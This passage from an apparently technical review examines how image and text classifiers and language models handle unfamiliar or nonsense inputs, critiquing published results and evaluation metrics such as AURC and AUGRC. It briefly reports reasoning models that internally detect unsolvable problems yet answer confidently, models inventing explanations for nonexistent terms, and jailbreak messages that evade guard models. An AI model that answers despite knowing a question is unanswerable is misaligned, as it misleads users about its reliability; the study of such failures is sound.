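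CEDA's results also show that a low score can depend closely on how the classifier was trained. Its confidence was 10.04% on uniform noise but 60.51% on the other kind. In Hein and colleagues' earlier experiments, where the training and test noise matched, it was 10.0%. ACET's confidence on house numbers was 26.3% in those experiments and 82.16% in this study. The networks and training details differed, so neither figure describes ACET in general.

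A large fall in confidence on unfamiliar images doesn't always make them easier to separate from familiar ones. With optimal transport, confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs fell by 21 points, but AUROC also fell, from 88.35% to 87.19%. A system that acts only on answers above a fixed confidence would probably make fewer mistakes on such photographs, but one that sets its threshold from familiar images would gain very little, because FPR95 fell only from 64.99% to 63.38%.

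### The cost on familiar images

Tang and colleagues write that their method reduces overconfidence "without sacrificing ID accuracy" (accuracy on familiar images), but their results contradict this. On CIFAR-10, test error rose from 5.79% to 7.52%, which is 173 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images, or 30% more than before. Error also rose on the other five familiar datasets, including from 23.03% to 27.73% on CIFAR-100 and from 23.87% to 26.43% on ImageNet. Some rival methods increase error more, and a user might gladly accept 173 extra mistakes to get confidence on house numbers down to 13%.

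One possible cause is that the published procedure doesn't check class labels when it picks a boundary. A blend of two trucks may still look like a truck, and penalising confidence on it would work against the rest of the training.

Evidence is mixed on whether outlier exposure reduces accuracy. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich found that a CIFAR-10 network's error was 5.16% with ordinary training, 5.27% after fine-tuning with outliers and 4.26% when they used outliers from the start. Tang and colleagues measured a rise in error from 5.79% to 6.80%. In Shen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, accuracy rose from 68.72% to 75.90% with outlier exposure, but every method that fine-tuned the whole network raised it to at least 73%, so the gain probably came from the extra training.

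The amount of outlier data may explain some of the differences. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) varied the share of training images that contained artificially inserted unfamiliar objects. Inserting them into a quarter of the images produced most of the improvement on unfamiliar objects, with almost no loss on familiar ones.

Training a classifier to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs can also make it less accurate on familiar classes in changed conditions, which test error on ordinary images may not show. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure reduced this accuracy by over 10%, a plausible side effect of training a network to be unsure about a large and varied set of images. Tang and colleagues tested their method on damaged CIFAR-10 photographs and counted a fall in mean confidence from 93.21% to 70.78% as a success.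 But these photographs still show familiar classes, so readers can't tell whether the fall is an improvement without accuracy figures.

Confidence on familiar images also needs checking. In Tang and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the network became less confident on unfamiliar images, but its average confidence on familiar ones rose from 79.70% to 88.93% while its accuracy on them fell from 76.13% to 73.57%. Its overconfidence on familiar images therefore grew from 3.6 to 15.4 percentage points. Tang and colleagues count the higher confidence on familiar images as an advantage. They also report calibration errors of at most 4.75% for every method on ImageNet. That is impossible for this network if its reported confidence and accuracy are correct, because calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

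The most extreme case in the same study is a noise-based method called CCUs. Of nine networks trained on CIFAR-100, the CCUs network had the lowest confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs, 45.70% compared with 56.34% after ordinary training, so it ranked best by that measure. But its test error was more than twice as high, 50.66% compared with 23.03%, and its confidence on familiar images was 56.43% compared with 82.96%. It was less confident on both familiar and unfamiliar images, which was appropriate given its higher error rate.

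### Keeping the test out of training

Test inputs can leak into training even when the two sets share no image, most obviously when both come from the same dataset or were made with the same recipe. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) divides its unfamiliar data into two groups and always takes the training outliers from the group it doesn't use for testing. This seems a sensible minimum, because Lee and Kang's fitted detectors did much worse on datasets left out of the fitting.

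Classes can overlap even when the images come from different places. In the street-scene experiment, 20 of the 90 kinds of object in the outlier vocabulary also occurred in the test sets. A tester can report results separately for the kinds of object that never appeared in training.

The effect of pretraining is easy to overlook. Li and colleagues compared 54 ImageNet models and found that those pretrained on ImageNet-21K had much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD but almost the same accuracy. The test images also come from ImageNet-21K, so these models had already learned from the classes that count as unknown in the test.

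Researchers can also leak test data into a method by using it to choose settings. Tang and colleagues tried autoencoders with three, five and seven layers and reported results for each on the same unfamiliar datasets. Confidence on house numbers was 24.95%, 13.18% and 14.27%, respectively. If these results guided their choice of five layers, the 13.18% slightly overstates the method's benefit, although even the highest of the three is far below the 84.22% from ordinary training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich avoided the problem by tuning on a third set of outliers, separate from those used for training and testing.

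A fair test therefore needs noise generated differently from the training noise, photographs of classes absent from both training and pretraining, and some classes that closely resemble the familiar ones. It also needs a new search for confident mistakes, run on the finished network. Nguyen and colleagues found that new searches kept fooling their digit networks after retraining, so reusing images that fooled an earlier version isn't enough. The search should also start from different images and allow larger changes than the training search did, because ACET's best results came from the region it had trained on.

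Testing a classifier on the kind of outliers used in its training still has a use. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, includes a network trained with labelled examples of the unfamiliar images it will face. The study treats that network's performance as a rough upper limit on what a developer could achieve by knowing the unfamiliar inputs in advance. Developers sometimes do know them, as when a camera always produces the same kind of static when its sensor fails. Training on that static is then sensible, and confidence on more of it is the right thing to measure.

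## Nonsense text and language models

A text classifier must assign a label even to gibberish, just as an image classifier must label static. In most experiments on nonsense text, researchers start with real sentences, then shuffle the words, sort them alphabetically, replace one sentence with a copy of another, or delete words until only one or two remain.

A damaged sentence, unlike static, can keep some of its meaning. "Boring a film dreadful" is ungrammatical, but readers can tell that the reviewer disliked the film, so a classifier that labels it negative with 95% confidence is arguably working correctly. In *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020) replaced a quarter of the words in Wikipedia passages with related words. The results were often ungrammatical, but people judged that 65% of the passages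 they checked had kept their meaning.

Even sentences that researchers wrote or selected as nonsense often make some sense to readers. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) took 200 sentences from five datasets of impossible or meaningless sentences. People classed only 45.5% of them as pure nonsense, and only 24.5% after reading a short context written by one of two language models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. One context raised the rating of "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale of how much sense it made, by describing lightning that made the objects in a portrait appear to run. The raters agreed with one another only weakly, so one person's judgment is weak evidence that a sentence is nonsense.

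### Nine ways to ruin a sentence

In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) tested language models that were first trained on large amounts of text, mostly by filling in missing words, and then trained further as classifiers. Their main model, RoBERTa-base, did three kinds of task: deciding whether one sentence (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open, whether two texts are paraphrases, and whether a film review is positive or negative.

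They damaged the inputs in nine ways. For tasks with two texts, they changed only one. Some methods rank words by importance, estimated from how strongly each word affected the model's loss. The last column gives the share of damaged texts that people found incomprehensible.

| Name | Change to the text | Incomprehensible |
|---|---|---|
| Sort | Words in alphabetical order | 94% |
| Reverse | Words in reverse order | 96% |
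| Shuffle | Random order, with no original neighbours left together | 94% |
| CopySort | Second text replaced by the first, sorted | 95% |
| Drop | Less important half deleted | 86% |
| Repeat | Less important half replaced by repeats of an important word | 100% |
| Replace | Less important half replaced by random words | 91% |
| CopyOne | Second text replaced by the first text's most important word | 100% |
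| PBSMT | New text from a crude translation system trained on one label | 80% |

Three crowd workers judged each text, and the majority decided. They judged 100 damaged texts per method and 900 undamaged ones, and found 8% of the undamaged ones incomprehensible. In a second check, other workers mentally repaired the damaged texts as best they could and then tried to do the classification task. Their accuracy fell to about chance, from 77% to 35% on sentence pairs with three possible labels and from 83% to 49% on film reviews with two.

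### Agreement and confidence

Gupta and colleagues measured agreement, which is the share of inputs that keep their original predicted label after the damage, and mean maximum confidence. They argue that on meaningless text, a reliable model should predict labels at random, with the lowest possible confidence.

CopySort and CopyOne are exceptions. Both replace one text in each pair with the other, so the original prediction no longer matters, and "agreement" is instead the share of pairs that the model labels as supporting or as paraphrases. The averages below include their agreement figures.

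| Dataset | Chance | Agreement, reordered words | Agreement, importance-based edits | Confidence, original text | Confidence, damaged text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 33% | 82.4% | 65.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 33% | 80.1% | 69.2% | 98.4% | 92.5% |
| QQP (paraphrases) | 50% | 89.3% | 81.6% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 50% | 84.1% | 75.4% | 98.4% | 97.8% |
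| SST-2 (film reviews) | 50% | 83.5% | 80.6% | 99.8% | 99.1% |

Text from the translation system gave lower agreement, between 57.0% and 75.2%. Mean confidence barely changed for any dataset, and on QQP it fell by about a tenth of a percentage point.

Agreement and confidence measure different failures. After the Repeat edit on MNLI, the model kept its original label only 49.7% of the time, but its mean confidence was still 90.5%.

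High agreement also doesn't prove that the model is using the damaged words. Suppose a model labels 70% of the original pairs "not a paraphrase" and gives that same label to all nonsense. Its agreement is 70%, even though the damaged words have no effect on its predictions.

Other designs did no better. On MNLI, average agreement ranged from 67.1% for BERT-base to 75.8% for ESIM-ELMo, an older network that reads words in sequence. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa had slightly higher agreement than their base versions.

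### How much of the confidence was justified?

An experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests that shuffling a text's words does not erase all information about its label, although they say that their edits do. A model trained only on shuffled film reviews classified 92.0% of ordinary reviews correctly, compared with 94.0% after normal training. It could not have learned to do this unless the shuffled reviews still carried information about their labels. Gupta and colleagues take the result as evidence that models rely on the wrong kind of clue. That may be true for sentence pairs, where "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" need different answers, but much of a review's sentiment is in its individual words.

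The model was overconfident on sorted film reviews whether or not such clues left them with a correct label. Agreement was 83.3%, and the model had been right on 94.0% of the original reviews. If the original labels still count as correct, its accuracy on the sorted reviews must therefore be between 77.3% and 89.3%. Its mean confidence on them was 99.3%, at least ten points too high.

### Remedies for scrambled text

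Three standard calibration methods lowered calibration error on ordinary MNLI examples from 0.11 to between 0.05 and 0.09, but left agreement on damaged text almost unchanged. Temperature scaling can't affect agreement because it never changes which label ranks first, so the small differences in its agreement scores on reordered text must have some other cause. But at the temperature of 3.21 that Gupta and colleagues fitted, it would lower the confidence of a three-label prediction from 95% to 61% if the other two labels were tied. Their calibration test measured only agreement, so it doesn't show how far confidence fell.

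They then compared three ways of rejecting nonsense. The simplest applies a temperature and rejects any text whose confidence is below a threshold. The second trains the model to have high entropy on damaged text, like the penalties used for images, and then applies a threshold. The third adds "invalid" as an extra class. The table gives the percentage of damaged texts that each method identified.

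| Dataset | Threshold alone | Entropy training and threshold | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 58.0% | 89.2% | 97.1% |
| SNLI | 54.7% | 93.5% | 98.4% |
| QQP | 29.2% | 88.7% | 95.2% |
| MRPC | 36.8% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| SST-2 | 35.8% | 95.4% | 96.4% |

Adding the extra class lowered accuracy on ordinary text by less than two percentage points on every dataset. But both trained methods saw all nine kinds of damage during training, so the last two columns are weak evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar kinds of nonsense.

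Gupta and colleagues also trained models with the extra class on one kind of damage at a time. A model trained on sorted text detected 99.4% of shuffled texts but only 29.3% of texts with half their words dropped. A model trained on CopySort detected 1.0% of texts containing random replacement words. Like the image classifiers trained on noise, these models had learned to recognise particular kinds of damage.

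### Deleting words until little remains

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, made nonsense by a search. Their method, input reduction, starts by measuring how much each word matters to the model's answer:

importance of a word = p(original answer, whole text) − p(original answer, text without that word)

"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" repeatedly removed the least important word from a text, measuring importance again after each removal, for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. It estimated importance from gradients to save time and explored several orders of deletion at once to find the shortest possible text.

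They applied this to three models: one that answered questions about a passage, one that judged sentence pairs from SNLI, and one that answered questions about pictures. They shortened only the question or the hypothesis and left the passage, premise or picture intact. Afterwards, both kinds of question averaged 2.3 words and hypotheses averaged 1.5.

In one passage, the inventor Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs. When asked what Tesla had spent the money on, the model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. After input reduction shortened the question to the word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. Across all the examples, confidence fell slightly for the reading and sentence-pair models and rose for the picture model.

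These confidences are partly a product of the search, because each step removes a word whose deletion lowers the model's confidence little or not at all. Deleting the same number of words at random might have lowered it much more. In that respect, reduced texts are more like fooling images than random static.

For each task, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. They asked some people to do the task with the full text and others to do it with the reduced text.

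| Task | People, full text | People, reduced text |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Sentence pairs: supports | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| Sentence pairs: leaves open | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| Sentence pairs: contradicts | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| Questions about a picture | 76.1% | 40.6% |

The first row is an F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. People also compared each reduced text with one of the same length made by deleting words at random, and overall they had no clear preference.

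The reduced texts were not always worthless as evidence, although Feng and colleagues conclude that they lack the information to support any label. If people had learned nothing from the reduced hypotheses in the sentence pairs, they would have chosen each label at the same rate whatever the right answer was, and their accuracies on the three labels would have added up to about 100%. They added up to 141%. People also correctly answered two in five of the reduced questions about pictures, which isn't surprising when a question such as "flower?" comes with a picture of a yellow flower. The reduced texts were still very poor evidence, and the models' confidence hardly reflected this.

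Overtraining doesn't seem to be the cause, since input reduction gave similar results on earlier versions of the reading model, saved during training. The weakness also appeared in a second model with a different design, which made the same prediction 81.3% of the time when Feng and colleagues gave it reduced hypotheses.

They then trained the models further to have high entropy on reduced texts. Accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed, but the search now stopped earlier. The average reduced question about a passage grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and people's score on these questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6. In the Tesla example, the question shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", and the model's confidence was 0.52. Training on randomly shortened texts brought no such improvement, so the improvement depended on training with texts the model had been confident about.

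### Confidence in a language model

The classifiers above have one output for each label. A language model that generates text gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A user can turn it into a classifier by asking, for example, whether a review is positive or negative, but must then decide what to count as the model's confidence.

One option is to take the probabilities of the permitted label tokens and rescale them to add up to one:

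confidence in label i = p(label i) / (sum of p over the permitted labels)

Suppose a user asks a language model to classify a string of scrambled words, and the next-token probabilities are as follows.

| Next token | Probability | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| "positive" | 1.8% | 90% |
| "negative" | 0.2% | 10% |
| All other tokens | 98% | Left out |

The reported confidence is 90%, although there is only a 2% chance that the model would begin its reply with either label. The 90% means that "positive" is nine times as likely as "negative". The confidence would be the same if the labels had probabilities of 90% and 10%, because rescaling discards their total probability, much as softmax discards the overall level of the logits.

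A tester should therefore report that total too. A low total could mean that the model was about to object to the text, or that it was about to give a label in another form. The other 98% might belong to "This", as the start of "This text makes no sense", to "The", as the start of "The review is positive", or to "Positive" with a capital letter. To tell which, the tester has to look at the likely tokens or let the model finish its reply.

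Confidence can also mean how often the model gives an answer over repeated samples. If the user in this example asked 1,000 times, about 18 replies would begin with "positive" and 2 with "negative". "Positive" would then make up 1.8% of all replies but 90% of those that begin with a label, so the measure again depends on whether replies without a label are counted. It also depends on the sampling temperature. At temperature zero, the model always picks its most probable token, so every reply is normally the same and the frequency is 100%, however uncertain the model was.

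A third option is to prompt the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words. The model generates this statement as text, and it may not match the token probabilities. A paper that reports "90% confidence" for a language model could be referring to any of these three quantities.

### From confidence to abstention

A language model can also decline to answer, and its confidence alone doesn't determine whether it will. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured confidence and abstention separately in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They first gave each model 1,000 four-option factual questions and recorded the probability of the chosen answer after fitting a temperature. Separately, they showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance"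 to "Almost certain". They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

They modelled the chance of abstaining as a smooth function of confidence. Leaving out a term for the difficulty of the question, it is

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × confidence)))

When b is negative, a model becomes less likely to abstain as its confidence rises. Its chance of abstaining is 50% at a confidence of −a/b, which is its implicit threshold. Suppose b is −10 for two models, while a is 4 for the first and 8 for the second. Their thresholds are then 0.4 and 0.8. At a confidence of 0.6, the first model abstains 12% of the time and the second 88%.

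Confidence predicted abstention far better than the other explanations Kumaran and colleagues tested, such as the topic of the question. Adding the stated ratings improved the prediction further, though they separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did. The researchers also changed Gemma's internal activity directly. Pushing it towards the pattern found on high-confidence questions made the model abstain less, and pushing it the other way made it abstain more. This is good evidence that confidence causally affects abstention.

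Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, and Kumaran and colleagues left it out of their analysis. Every question had a correct answer among its options, so the experiment doesn't show whether confidence falls on nonsense.

### Invented terms and incoherent questions

Recent tests of language models on nonsense mostly record whether a model abstains, not the probabilities it assigns. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made 62,411 names for things that don't exist by recombining parts of real names, as in "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply was an abstention.

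Jung and Gonen ran the full test on six small open models. Gemma 3 12B answered as if the thing existed 73.3% of the time and Mistral 7B 33.9%, compared with 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over these four and the other two, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B, the rate was 16.2% for questions about whether the thing existed and 33.4% for questions about what it meant. Jung and Gonen also tested larger models on parts of the benchmark, and even frontier models did not reliably abstain when a question presupposed that the thing existed.

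A low hallucination rate isn't always a sign of good judgement, since models that abstained more on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones. Some invented names also have a natural meaning. Levamisole is a drug, so explaining "levamisole dermatitis" as a skin inflammation caused by levamisole is a sensible guess, but the benchmark counts any such explanation as a hallucination.

BullshitBench v2 uses incoherent questions built from real technical terms. Arena reports results for models available in early 2026 on 100 questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three language models graded each reply, and the table shows the share of replies in which the tested model clearly rejected the question.

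| Model | Clear rejection |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

With 100 questions, the standard error is about five percentage points for a score near 50%. One of the three graders was Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in first place, and the graders agreed only about 80% of the time. None of these problems could plausibly account for the gap between 91% and 13%. Progress has been fast in some cases. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time.

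Reasoning longer before answering doesn't reliably help models reject nonsense. In Arena's results, several families of models rejected fewer nonsense questions when they reasoned at length. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in 20 models from mid-2025 on questions with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Training a model to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A careful system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) raised abstention, but Kirichenko and colleagues don't think it fixed the models' underlying difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty.

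Arena suggests that training for reasoning rewards models for solving whatever they are given. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports this. It found internal signs that reasoning models had detected that a problem was unsolvable, yet the models often failed to abstain. A definite answer to a nonsensical question is therefore poor evidence that such a model's internal uncertainty was low.

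### Moderation classifiers

Some companies use language models as guard models, which label a user's message or another model's reply as safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The models tended to be overconfident, and their confidence was especially unreliable on jailbreak attacks, which are messages written to bypass a model's safeguards. They also performed poorly when the replies came from different kinds of models. These guard models are now old, and the inputs, though unfamiliar in style, still had correct labels.

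Gibberish can also have a correct label. A random string of words is harmless, so a classifier that labels it "safe" with 99% confidence may be right. The same label would be dangerous if the apparent gibberish were an encoded harmful request.

The same study found that contextual calibration helps when no labelled examples are available for fitting a temperature. This method uses an almost empty input, such as "N/A", to measure a model's bias towards one label. Suppose a guard model gives "N/A" a probability of 0.8 for "unsafe" and 0.2 for "safe". The method divides each later probability by the "N/A" probability for the same label, then rescales the results to add up to one. A message that originally had 0.9 for "unsafe" then gets 0.69.

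The corrected probabilities for "N/A" itself are always 0.5 and 0.5, so a tester who used "N/A" as the nonsense input would find any corrected guard model perfectly uncertain, regardless of how it handled other meaningless text.

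## When a confident failure is a more severe one

The main argument for treating a confident failure as more severe is that an error does more damage when nothing stops it, and many systems use confidence to decide which answers to stop. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) describes the usual arrangement in medicine, where the model answers if its confidence is above a threshold and a person answers if it is below. If a classifier mislabels an unfamiliar scan with a confidence of 0.60, a doctor may catch the error, but at 0.97 the same wrong label may go into the patient's record unchecked.

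Higher confidence makes a failure more severe only if a system compares the confidence with a threshold or a person reads it. A doctor who sees "97%" may check a scan less carefully than one who sees "60%". But a phone app that files each photograph under its top label will misfile a picture of static the same way at either confidence.

### Choosing a threshold

Say that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining costs d, because a person then has to look at the input. If the top class is right with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. Answering is therefore cheaper when

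1 − p < d, or p > 1 − d.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) calls this Chow's rule and gives it as the optimal policy for any number of classes. With d = 0.05, a wrong answer is as bad as 20 referrals and the threshold is 0.95. The classifier then answers on an unfamiliar input if its confidence is 0.97, but refers the input to a person if its confidence is 0.60. The rewards that Kang and colleagues used in their abstention experiment imply a threshold of 0.8.

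Chow's rule needs the true probability of being right, but a deployed system has only the classifier's confidence. No label is right for an image of static, so p is zero and the system should always abstain. Let S be the share of such inputs with confidence above the threshold. Their average cost is then

S × 1 + (1 − S) × d = d + (1 − d)S.

This depends only on S and d, not on the mean confidence. In the earlier five-image example, Model A had the lower mean confidence, but with d = 0.05 its loss is 0.24 per image, compared with 0.05 for Model B.

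Once an answer has passed the threshold, extra confidence doesn't change the decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and d = 0.2, where it doesn't matter whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. Changes below the threshold don't matter either, so lowering a network's confidence on static from 0.60 to 0.10 wouldn't change that system's decision.

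Using the mean has some justification because a tester usually doesn't know the threshold. If users' thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a share c of users would accept an answer with confidence c, so the mean confidence on static would equal the average share of wrong answers that get through. But an even spread is unrealistic, because a user with a threshold of 0.3 would have to consider a referral 70% as bad as an error. If every threshold lies between 0.90 and 0.99, lowering confidence from 0.80 to 0.40 stops no errors, while lowering it from 0.99 to just below 0.90 stops every error. Yet the first change lowers the mean more than four times as much.

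### Penalties for extreme confidence

A tester without a threshold can instead score each output by its distance from the ideal, a uniform distribution. Two common scores are the cross-entropy with the uniform distribution, which some training methods use as a penalty, and the squared distance, Σ (pₖ − 1/K)². The table compares them for two classes.

| Confidence | Cross-entropy with uniform | Squared distance |
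|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.320 |
| 0.99 | 2.31 | 0.480 |
| 0.999 | 3.45 | 0.498 |
| 0.9999 | 4.61 | 0.4998 |

When confidence rises from 0.99 to 0.999, cross-entropy increases by half, but squared distance increases by less than 4%. Each additional 9 in the confidence adds about 1.15 to the cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, while the squared distance never exceeds 0.5.

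The choice between cross-entropy and squared distance can change which network looks worse. Suppose one network has a confidence of 0.9 on every noise image, and another has 0.6 on four fifths of them and 0.9999 on the rest. The second is worse by cross-entropy (1.49 against 1.20), but the first is worse by squared distance (0.32 against 0.12).

Neither score is correct in general, and choosing one means judging how much extreme confidence matters. The step from 0.99 to 0.999 matters only to users whose thresholds lie between those values, which means they consider an error 100 to 1,000 times as bad as a referral. Such users exist, and a steep penalty near certainty makes sense for them. For someone with a threshold of 0.8, both confidences lead to the same error.

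Cross-entropy also requires the tester to decide how to handle saturated outputs, because it becomes infinite when the computer has rounded a probability to zero. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers that can decline to answer, raises any probability below 10⁻¹⁵ to that value before taking its logarithm. The worst possible two-class score in the table's terms would be 17.3 with that floor and 8.1 with a floor of 10⁻⁷. A few saturated images can dominate an average, so the choice of floor can partly determine the result.

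### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows how a classifier performs at every threshold. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses a version in which coverage is the share of predictions the system keeps, starting with the most confident, and risk is the error rate among them. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all coverages, so lower is better.

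The table shows a classifier that makes one error in four predictions. Its accuracy is 75% in every row, and only the confidence rank of the error changes.

| Rank of the error | Risk when keeping 1, 2, 3 and 4 predictions | AURC | Average share of all predictions that are kept errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident | 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
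| Third | 0, 0, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Least confident | 0, 0, 0, 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The same error raises AURC more than eight times as much when it is the most confident prediction as when it is the least confident.

Unfamiliar inputs can go into the same ranking, where each one counts as an error whenever the system keeps it. The AURC then depends on how many the tester adds. For the same network, it will be much higher on a test set that is half noise images than on one with only a few.

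Pooling predictions from several networks can also distort the curve. The Pap smear study trained five networks on different parts of the data and fitted a separate temperature to each. According to the study, ranking all their predictions together can give an area under the curve quite different from the average of the five separate areas.

### Silent failures

A silent failure is a wrong answer that the system accepts. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* argues that much research on unfamiliar inputs is meant to prevent silent failures but doesn't measure them. A typical test checks whether a detector can recognize an image from another dataset, not whether the classifier got the image wrong.

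The paper illustrates the difference with a classifier for apes and bears. If the classifier correctly recognises a kind of ape missing from its training data, rejecting the picture has no benefit. If it mistakes a familiar bear for an ape, the detector still scores better on the usual test by accepting the picture.

The paper recommends AURC because it reflects both how often a classifier is wrong and how well its confidence identifies the errors. ConfidNet separated right from wrong answers better than a simple baseline that averages a network's softmax outputs over several runs with random dropout. But dropout also improved accuracy, and the baseline had the lower, and therefore better, AURC on two datasets of small photographs.

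In tests on six datasets, no published method beat softmax confidence across the full range of realistic failures. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did best when the images were very different from the training data, such as house numbers given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. They mostly lost that advantage on new classes that resembled the known ones, and softmax confidence did better on damaged images and new varieties of known classes.

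In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) ran similar tests on chest X-rays, skin images, cell microscopy and lung scans. None of the confidence scores they tried reliably prevented silent failures. For skin images, softmax confidence had an AURC (the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds) of 0.5% on familiar cases and 49.3% on kinds of lesion that they had left out of training.

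Results for one change didn't always carry over to another change of the same kind. One score was the best when the new skin images came from a New York hospital, but not when they came from Barcelona.

Bungert and colleagues also point out that a perfectly calibrated classifier can still fail silently. Of every 100 answers with a calibrated confidence of 0.97, three are wrong, and all three pass a threshold of 0.95.

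### How much should the most confident errors count?

AURC weights the most confident errors heavily. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this weight is excessive. Selective risk divides the errors by the number of predictions kept, which is small at low coverage, so a single error there raises the risk a lot. Traub and colleagues instead divide by the total number of inputs, as in the last column of the table above, and call the result generalised risk. The area under its curve, AUGRC, is the average share of all inputs that end in a silent failure.

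An error's weight depends on G, the share of inputs with lower confidence. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) shows that an error's weight in AURC is −ln(1 − G). In AUGRC the weight is G, because the system keeps the error at a share G of coverage levels.

| Inputs with lower confidence than the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
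| 99% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.999 |

The two measures disagree much as cross-entropy and squared distance do, because one gives an error increasing weight as it approaches the top of the ranking, while the weight given by the other levels off.

When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, AURC ranked one method above another that had higher accuracy and ranked its errors better. The second method scored worse because a few of its 446 errors were very confident. The images behind those few errors turned out to be highly ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC had mostly penalised faults in the test set.

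*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) nevertheless prefers a measure based on AURC, because it focuses on systems that keep only their most confident predictions. The choice made little difference there, since the two measures ranked methods similarly (a rank correlation of 0.91). AUGRC is better for a general comparison, but AURC seems better for a system that will automate only the small share of its work it is most confident about, provided that someone has checked the labels of the most confident errors.

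Like AUROC, both measures use only the order of the confidences, so neither shows how many errors would pass a fixed threshold.

### Which wrong class the network picks

Two errors with the same confidence can have very different consequences, depending on the label. One way to take the label into account is to arrange the classes in a tree and count the levels from the true class up to the first branch it shares with the predicted class. Labelling a wolf "dog" is then a much smaller error than labelling it "lorry", because wolves and dogs are both canines.

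Such a distance is of little use for nonsense inputs like static, which have no place in the tree, so no label is closer to the truth than another. It can also be a poor guide to harm. A mole and a melanoma both grow from pigment cells, and the distance between them is the same in both directions, but calling a melanoma a mole can be fatal, while the reverse mistake may lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

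An alternative is to decide in advance which classes matter most. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) measures errors on a list of critical classes at each level of coverage. Its main safety measure doesn't count mistaking one critical class for another, which makes sense if both would lead to urgent treatment.

A more general method gives every kind of error its own penalty. A network can't learn these penalties from images alone. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) treats them as clinical preferences that someone sets outside the algorithm.

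Risk-coverage curves can be misleading when errors have different costs. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have identical curves but different real costs. For example, suppose two systems each make one error that costs 1 and one that costs 100, at the same two positions in their confidence rankings. The first system is more confident in the error that costs 1, and the second is more confident in the error that costs 100. Their curves are the same, but any threshold between the two positions lets through an error that costs 1 in the first system and 100 in the second. *UtilityBench* also proves that AURC and a cost-based measure can rank two systems in opposite orders.

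### Skin conditions that the classifier never learned

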